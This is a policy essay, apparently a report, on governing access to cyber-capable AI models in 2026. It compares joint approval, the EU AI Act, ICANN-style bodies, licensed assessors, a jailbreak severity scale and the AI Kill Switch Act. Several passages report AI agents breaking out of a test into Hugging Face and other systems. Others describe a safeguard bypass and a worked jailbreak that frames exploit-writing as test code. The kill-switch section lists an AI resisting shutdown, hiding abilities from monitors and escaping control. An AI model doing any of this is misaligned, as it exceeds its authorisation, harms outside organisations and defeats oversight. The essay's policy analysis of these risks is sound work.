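If a company and a government can each block an applicant, they will admit fewer attackers but also refuse more defenders. Anthropic and US officials have jointly reviewed applications to the top tier of Anthropic's programme since October. Suppose each would wrongly admit 10 percent of bad applicants and wrongly refuse 10 percent of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, they admit only 1 percent of the bad applicants (0.1 × 0.1) but refuse 19 percent of the good ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Joint approval is a good way to keep attackers out, but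 it makes appeals more important because either reviewer can wrongly refuse a defender.

### Allies, regulators and banks

Europe's experience shows that even close allies had little say. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, expected to get Anthropic's models in June. The American export-control order cut it off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

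ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which the EU still could not use, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports. But ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesman said in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

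Britain's AISI had tested Anthropic's models from early on, but the June order also cut off its access. At the G7 summit later that month, leaders talked of "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies. Axios reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the order, was leading talks there about widening access. Britain and the EU therefore had to bargain with both Anthropic and the US government, which could overrule the company.

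Banks outside the United States had similar trouble. In July Harriet Rees, the British government's AI adviser for banking, said that the few institutions in Britain with access to Mythos were mainly branches of American banks. Large British banks had no timetable for getting access, according to *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Anthropic replied that it was gradually opening the model to institutions outside the United States. Rees wants Britain to work with AI companies from other countries as well, and to consider bringing important AI suppliers under financial regulation.

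The delay matters more for a bank than for most users. A bank receives repairs to Linux or Firefox no matter who finds the flaws, but only the bank and its contractors can search its private code. If a bank fixes half of its remaining flaws every 60 days, as in the earlier illustration, starting three months late will leave it with almost three times as many unfixed flaws at any later date as starting on time would.

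American institutions were not guaranteed access either. In April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos Preview. The Fed then went at least three months without the model while other institutions started patching, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. The Fed declined to comment, and it was unclear in July whether it had since gained access. A supervisor without the model has to rely on the banks it supervises to describe what the model finds.

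### What the EU can order

The EU has more legal power over models than over access to them. Its AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

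The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the developer restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

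The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and has since sent its first formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

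The Commission can order a company to stop supplying a model in Europe, but the Act doesn't let it order the company to supply defenders such as ENISA or a European hospital. It can demand access to evaluate a model's risks, which is a different task from searching Europe's own software for flaws. If a developer never offers a model in the EU, most of the Act may not apply to it. Strict enforcement could therefore give a cautious developer a reason not to give Europeans access.

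The Act provides much more accountability to developers than the American arrangements do. The rules are public, a company can respond before the Commission acts, and EU courts can review the decision. These protections do little for a defender whom a developer has refused access.

### Countries with little to bargain with

Poorer countries lack the EU's market power. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it counted partners in more than 15 countries, while the United Nations has 193 members. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) calls for an end to "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on advanced AI. The institute also wants binding accountability in place of the advisory committees and consultations that African governments have mostly used.

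Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November that small states often have no chance to shape the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. The switch would let Barbados stop relying on a faulty service, but an attacker in another country could still use the same model against it, so the island would still depend on decisions made elsewhere.

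These countries have mostly been offered help building their own capacity. A November summit in Barbados proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has also proposed a global fund. Neither would put a country on the access list for a restricted American model, but shared chips could run an open-weight one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model available since November, matches Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. Open weights may be the only dependable access to such abilities for a government without influence in Washington or San Francisco, which is a real drawback of any plan to restrict open weights. But releasing the weights also gives those abilities to people who might attack that government.

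### The people who maintain the code

Open-source maintainers gained more access during 2026 but little authority over it. The Linux Foundation was among Glasswing's launch partners and gets much of its money from large technology companies. Individual maintainers can now apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, but the two companies still decide whom to accept. When the White House previewed its review framework in August, officials largely left open-source developers out.

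Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government identity document, which shuts out maintainers who work under a pseudonym. It has a good reason to ask, because a record of useful contributions does not prove that a person means well. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, after spending about two years winning its maintainer's trust.

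Giving maintainers a real say is also difficult because nobody represents them all. There are millions of them, they work for rival companies or for no one, and they have never elected a common body. They have much more influence over how individual flaws are handled. The PHP maintainers chose when to publish their fix, and several other projects asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. An access programme could at least ask projects what help they want before sending them more findings.

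### The "public core" norm

In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace proposed a norm to protect the internet's "public core", its term for routing, the domain name system, security cryptography and physical cables. Under the norm, states and others should not carry out, or knowingly allow, activity that intentionally and substantially damages the core's general availability or integrity.

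This norm is mainly about attacks. Someone who used an AI model to corrupt routing across a continent would clearly break it. A developer that releases a model does not normally intend such damage, and knowing that some customer might cause it is different from knowingly allowing a particular attack. The norm would more plausibly apply to a developer that saw an attack under way and left the account open. Governments can keep a flaw in the public core secret without breaking the norm, as long as they do not use the flaw to cause substantial damage.

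The norm is not binding, and its list leaves out most widely reused software. It still helps set priorities, because it focuses on what everyone depends on rather than on the largest customers. The EU gave it some legal weight in 2019 by telling ENISA to support the security of the public core. That task gave ENISA a strong claim to early access to Mythos, but it waited until September.

### Could ICANN or the IETF take this on?

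The internet already has bodies that make worldwide decisions without taking orders from governments. ICANN, the non-profit that controls the list of top-level domains, worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department until October 2016. Registries, domain name sellers, technical groups and representatives of ordinary users now develop its policies and choose its board, partly through a joint committee. Governments advise the board through a committee of their own. If they agree on their advice, the board can reject it only by a 60 percent vote and must explain why.

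The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols, including BGP. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Its working groups aim for "rough consensus", which means they answer objections on their merits rather than just counting votes. Participants can appeal decisions to higher levels of the organisation. The IETF cannot force anyone to use its standards, so its influence depends on engineers finding them good. The IETF decides what a protocol needs, and ICANN keeps the registers of protocol numbers on the IETF's behalf.

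In the dispute over the domain .amazon, ICANN's procedures gave the applicant reasons and an outside review, which nobody got for the June order, but the process took eight years. The retailer Amazon applied for the domain in 2012. Countries around the Amazon river objected, the governments' committee advised against it, and ICANN's board rejected the application in 2014. In 2017 an independent panel found that the board had deferred to the governments without establishing good reasons of its own. The board later reversed its decision, and ICANN added the domain in 2020.

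Neither the IETF nor ICANN could take over access decisions in its current form. The IETF works in public, but an access decision may depend on unpatched flaws or secret intelligence. For this reason, Dan Kaminsky's group arranged the 2008 repair of the domain name system privately, outside the IETF's normal process. ICANN can keep secrets, but it has no expertise in testing AI models and avoids deciding who deserves to be online. When Ukraine asked it to withdraw Russia's .ru domain in 2022, it refused because it saw its job as keeping the internet working for everyone.

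ICANN also has leverage that an AI body would lack. Nearly everyone uses the same list of top-level domains, so a registry that ICANN leaves off the list is almost unreachable. No such list exists for AI models, and Moonshot could ignore a new body's decisions as easily as it ignores American ones. The United States still has some power over ICANN, which is a California non-profit and has to obey American law. A new body could copy ICANN's rules on giving reasons and allowing outside review more easily than it could copy ICANN's authority.

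### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026 to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil-society signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

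The signatories agreed to work on a common way of evaluating the most advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results. They also promised to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks, build ways to shut their models down, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Countries without access to a restricted model would at least learn from published evaluations what the model can do.

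The declaration does not mention access lists or give anyone a right to be on one. It also sets no shared limits on risk, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained about its lack of enforcement power. The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main authority is the US government, which has not signed and keeps its own review voluntary. Macron has suggested making agreement to the principles a condition of market access, which would give the declaration some force if the EU adopted the idea.

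At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that need it. He said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

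Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. It does reach more countries than the United States, the European Union or any company. At its first global meeting on AI governance in July, 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion about AI. But the UN represents governments, some of which do not answer to their own people, and it has no power to make a developer hand over a model for testing. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

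Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the appeal. If governments meet Guterres's deadline, they will have a framework by November 2027. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models on cyber tasks in 2027.

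## How could the decision be divided?

Several proposals from 2026 would divide control of dangerous models between developers, outside assessors and the government. They are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose an American developer has trained a hosted model that finds serious flaws in widely used server software. The developer has built classifiers to block attackers and wants to sell the model to everyone. A foreign rival that American law does not bind will publish a comparable open-weight model in six months.

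In the earlier illustration, defenders halve a backlog of 1,000 flaws every 60 days. If they start immediately, 125 flaws remain when the rival's version arrives. If they wait 30 days, 177 remain, and if they wait 90 days, 354 remain. A good arrangement would therefore give the model quickly to the people who maintain the server software, delay general release until someone has tested the classifiers, and let somebody act fast if the classifiers fail.

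### A government power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. He argued that the government should have the power to "block or deter" the release of a frontier model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein points out that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

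Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would work as follows:

1. The developer tests its models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and a general risk report at least every six months.
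2. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer examines the models and the unredacted reports, then publishes its own review.
3. A government agency can act if the developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
4. The agency can seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

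Anthropic lists several ways to restrain the agency, and legislators could combine them. They could require the agency to sue and let a court impose the penalty. The agency could still issue temporary orders for imminent dangers, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. Legislators could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Under that last restraint, officials would have had no valid ground for the June order. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, but Amazon could not have served as an independent evaluator because it is a large investor in Anthropic. The restraint would also stop an agency from acting on secret intelligence that a hostile group was using a model, which is a serious weakness in an emergency.

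The evaluator's review might also come too late. The developer of the server model would publish its own test results at release, but the review might have to wait for the next six-monthly risk report, and the rival's version could be out by then. Legislators could require the review before release, but the power to block would then work much more like a licence.

OpenAI's own blueprint, published on 2 June, would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release, but would not let it block them. If CAISI warned officials that the server model's classifiers were weak, the developer could still sell the model the same day. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's poor staffing in 2026 would therefore weaken the requirement.

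The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the safety laws of states such as California and New York. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Khan warns that replacing the state laws before CAISI has working tests could leave a gap of several years.

### Private assessors with a government licence

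Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, would regulate AI developers rather than their models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he proposes that private auditors check whether developers follow their own safety plans, including when they use unreleased models internally. The government would license the auditors. It could require developers to be certified, or reward those that are with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits.

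Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay experts more than agencies can, buy computing power quickly and perhaps win acceptance abroad. He focuses on companies rather than individual models because developers release models often and may soon update them daily, and because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Audits of internal use might also have uncovered weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the proposal, which he says is his own.

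An auditor who checks a company against its own plan cannot do much about a bad plan. If the server model's developer had promised only to test for attacks on power grids, it could pass the audit without testing for attacks on web servers. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to start, and that auditors would learn enough within a few years to help write a common one.

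A similar bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with several colleagues. The largest developers would have to hire assessors licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. Assessors could see unredacted records at any time, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then issue an emergency order. Violating such an order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation.

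For the server model, the FRONTIER Act would have one clear advantage over the arrangements of June 2026, because an assessor would already know the developer's safeguards and could judge a reported bypass within days. But the assessor might well decide that the model was dangerous without being an *imminent* catastrophe, and the release would then go ahead.

Supporters expect competition between assessors to improve their methods. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed assessors and is affiliated with Ball, stresses that the government could revoke the licence of an assessor that did poor work. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that competition could lower standards, because developers would typically choose and pay their assessors. A strict assessor might lose customers long before the government noticed that a lenient one was doing bad work.

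Anthropic's framework suggests ways to reduce this conflict of interest, such as paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. This incentive works better for ordinary accidents than for damage to shared infrastructure, because a flaw in common server software could harm thousands of companies at once and the losses could exceed what any insurer can pay.

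The assessors also need to improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that could detect deception. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five licensed assessors and Virginia is studying the idea, while a California bill to protect certified developers from lawsuits failed.

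### Would the rules favour large companies?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan similarly compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier market.

The size of this effect depends on where legislators set the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in Anthropic's framework, would spend 4 percent of its revenue on compliance. A company with $5 billion, which PolicyRisk gives as the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers, would spend 0.4 percent. In a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office, supporters of the Act say it spares smaller innovators by tying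 coverage to large spending on AI research.

High thresholds protect small companies, but they also exempt any small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. As computing needs fall, more companies will be able to do so. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but applying it would require testing small developers' models. Governments could pay for those tests so that start-ups wouldn't have to.

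### Federal research centres and published partner criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) would keep the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 but reassign some of its roles. Currently, the NSA's director helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, while agencies would still make the final decision. Candidates include MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

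These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so they could probably start sooner than a new industry of private assessors. They do not depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the government, and the Defense Department would appoint the assessors who check the judgement of its own agency, the NSA. The centres would be more independent if several departments appointed them, or if they had a right to publish unclassified disagreements.

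The federation also suggests a way to decide who gets early access. NIST, the standards institute, would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners by the functions they perform. For the server model, applicants might have to maintain or distribute software that runs on at least a million servers and be able to release a fix within a week. A volunteer project could meet this requirement as easily as a large company if it had help with repairs.

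Published criteria would be especially useful if the government applied them before the review ended. The developer could give the server software's maintainers access on the first day, while assessors spent 30 days testing the classifiers for the public version. This would avoid most of the harm from the delay. At present, partners have to wait until the review ends.

Eligibility would still not guarantee access, because a developer could decline to serve a qualified maintainer or skip the review, which is voluntary. The criteria would also come from an American agency, even though many people who maintain server software live elsewhere.

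### A common scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic and the government had no common way of measuring how serious the bypass of Fable 5 was. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. As Anthropic described it on 30 June, the scale has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do.
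- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The draft describes low and high levels for each criterion but has no formula for combining the criteria. Suppose each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3. A researcher discovers that the server model writes exploits when asked to turn crash reports into test code. No public model can write these exploits, but the technique works for only one kind of attack and takes an expert dozens of attempts. Only the researcher and the developer know it. A month later, someone posts a version online that works on the first try. Five months after that, the rival releases its open-weight model, which writes the same exploits for anyone who asks.

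| Criterion | When reported | After the post | After the rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of all four | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Capability gain × sum of the others | 3 | 21 | 0 |

Adding the scores is misleading. The final sum is higher than the first, even though by then the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Multiplying by capability gain fixes this. The example also shows that a score can become outdated within a day, so the developer has to keep revising it.

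Under Anthropic's draft, a developer would have to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. Anthropic also promised a team to watch for reports around the clock. If both sides had applied the draft's scale to Amazon's report, they would have focused on capability gain, which they could have tested immediately by giving the same tasks to weaker models, as Anthropic later did.

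None of the four criteria measures how many people depend on the software under attack. A jailbreak that works against only one program scores low on breadth even if that program runs a third of all websites, so a scale for shared infrastructure needs a fifth criterion for the number of people exposed. The scale also does not specify who assigns the scores. A developer has a commercial reason to score its own failures low, and an agency that wants to justify an order has a reason to score them high. An outside tester that both sides accepted in advance would be more credible than either.

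### An emergency off switch

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. The bill, H.R. 9917, would give the government an emergency power over models already in use. It would not create a review before release or determine who gets access.

Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

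- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it or by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

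The response must be proportionate to the incident. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but must obey in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose all of it in 25 days, but the largest developers could afford to resist for much longer.

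The bill is much better suited to a system that acts on its own than to one that follows an attacker's instructions. It would have no effect when the server model was released, because the ability to find flaws is not an incident. A jailbreak alone would probably not qualify either. If criminals used the model to cause $100 million in damage, lawyers could argue about whether the criminals counted as its "operator" and had therefore intended the result.

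CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the off switch a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The comparison is weak because the flaw in Clipper let users avoid government wiretaps, and developers can already switch off their hosted models, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But attackers could do more damage with a shutdown mechanism as banks and power companies come to rely on AI. Under the bill, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when writing the rules.

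The same article makes a stronger objection to the bill's exclusion of incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the exclusion might cover that incident. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so CISA could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could plausibly argue that the exclusion still applied. Legislators could remove the doubt by excluding only incidents that affect nobody outside the test.

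On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted the bill to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. After that, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Trump has threatened to veto their legislation. But according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

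### What American courts would allow

A law that made developers wait for permission could be challenged as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee probably protects algorithms and the text people create with AI models, but probably not model weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases with enough procedural safeguards. An order to keep AI research secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous models, which is a reason for some caution about their prediction on licensing.

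The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly and go to court to block a film, and the court had to rule promptly. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue follows this pattern closely. A compulsory licence based on a secret threshold would be much easier to challenge, since developers could not know what they had to prove.

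Mark and Scher see slow administration as a bigger obstacle than free speech. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance, and agencies then usually have to publish a draft rule and consider comments. Even if an agency proposed a rule the day the server model was completed, the rival's version would almost certainly arrive before the rule was final. Congress would have to set the tests, deadlines and emergency powers beforehand.

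Congress could not easily make the agency independent of the president. In the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Once and Future Fable 5* that this makes it much harder to keep AI regulation out of party politics. The ruling is also a good reason to involve courts and outside assessors, whom the president cannot dismiss so easily.

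### Choosing users, at home and abroad

The proposals mostly deal with testing and stopping models, and say much less about who gets to use them:

| Proposal | Sets the standard | Tests the model | Chooses users | Can stop a release | Hears the developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Congress and an agency | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Developer | Agency, or a court at its request | Courts |
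| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with developers | CAISI | Developer | Nobody | No block to appeal |
| Ball's plan | Developers at first | Licensed private auditors | Developer | Auditors, if certificates are compulsory | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department | Licensed private assessors | Developer | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Courts |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | NSA, with NIST for partner criteria | Federal research centres | Developer and government, using published criteria | Nobody | No right to sue under the order |
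| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security | Nobody before release | Developer | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | The secretary, then a federal appeals court |

The appeals listed here are for developers. A maintainer refused access by the server model's developer would usually have to ask the same developer again. Legislators could give refused applicants a quick hearing before one of the licensed assessors, who would already know the model and its safeguards.

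International proposals are far less detailed. Neither the Paris Call nor the UN secretary-general's appeal of November 2026 gives an international body the power to choose a model's users or stop its release. In a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that a country can regulate AI use within its borders but can't limit which abilities exist worldwide, because the research is public and anyone can buy computing power. Ball hopes the United States and the EU will agree to accept the same private audit, which might be a modest first step. The auditors would still need the foreign rival's consent to examine its model before it published the weights.
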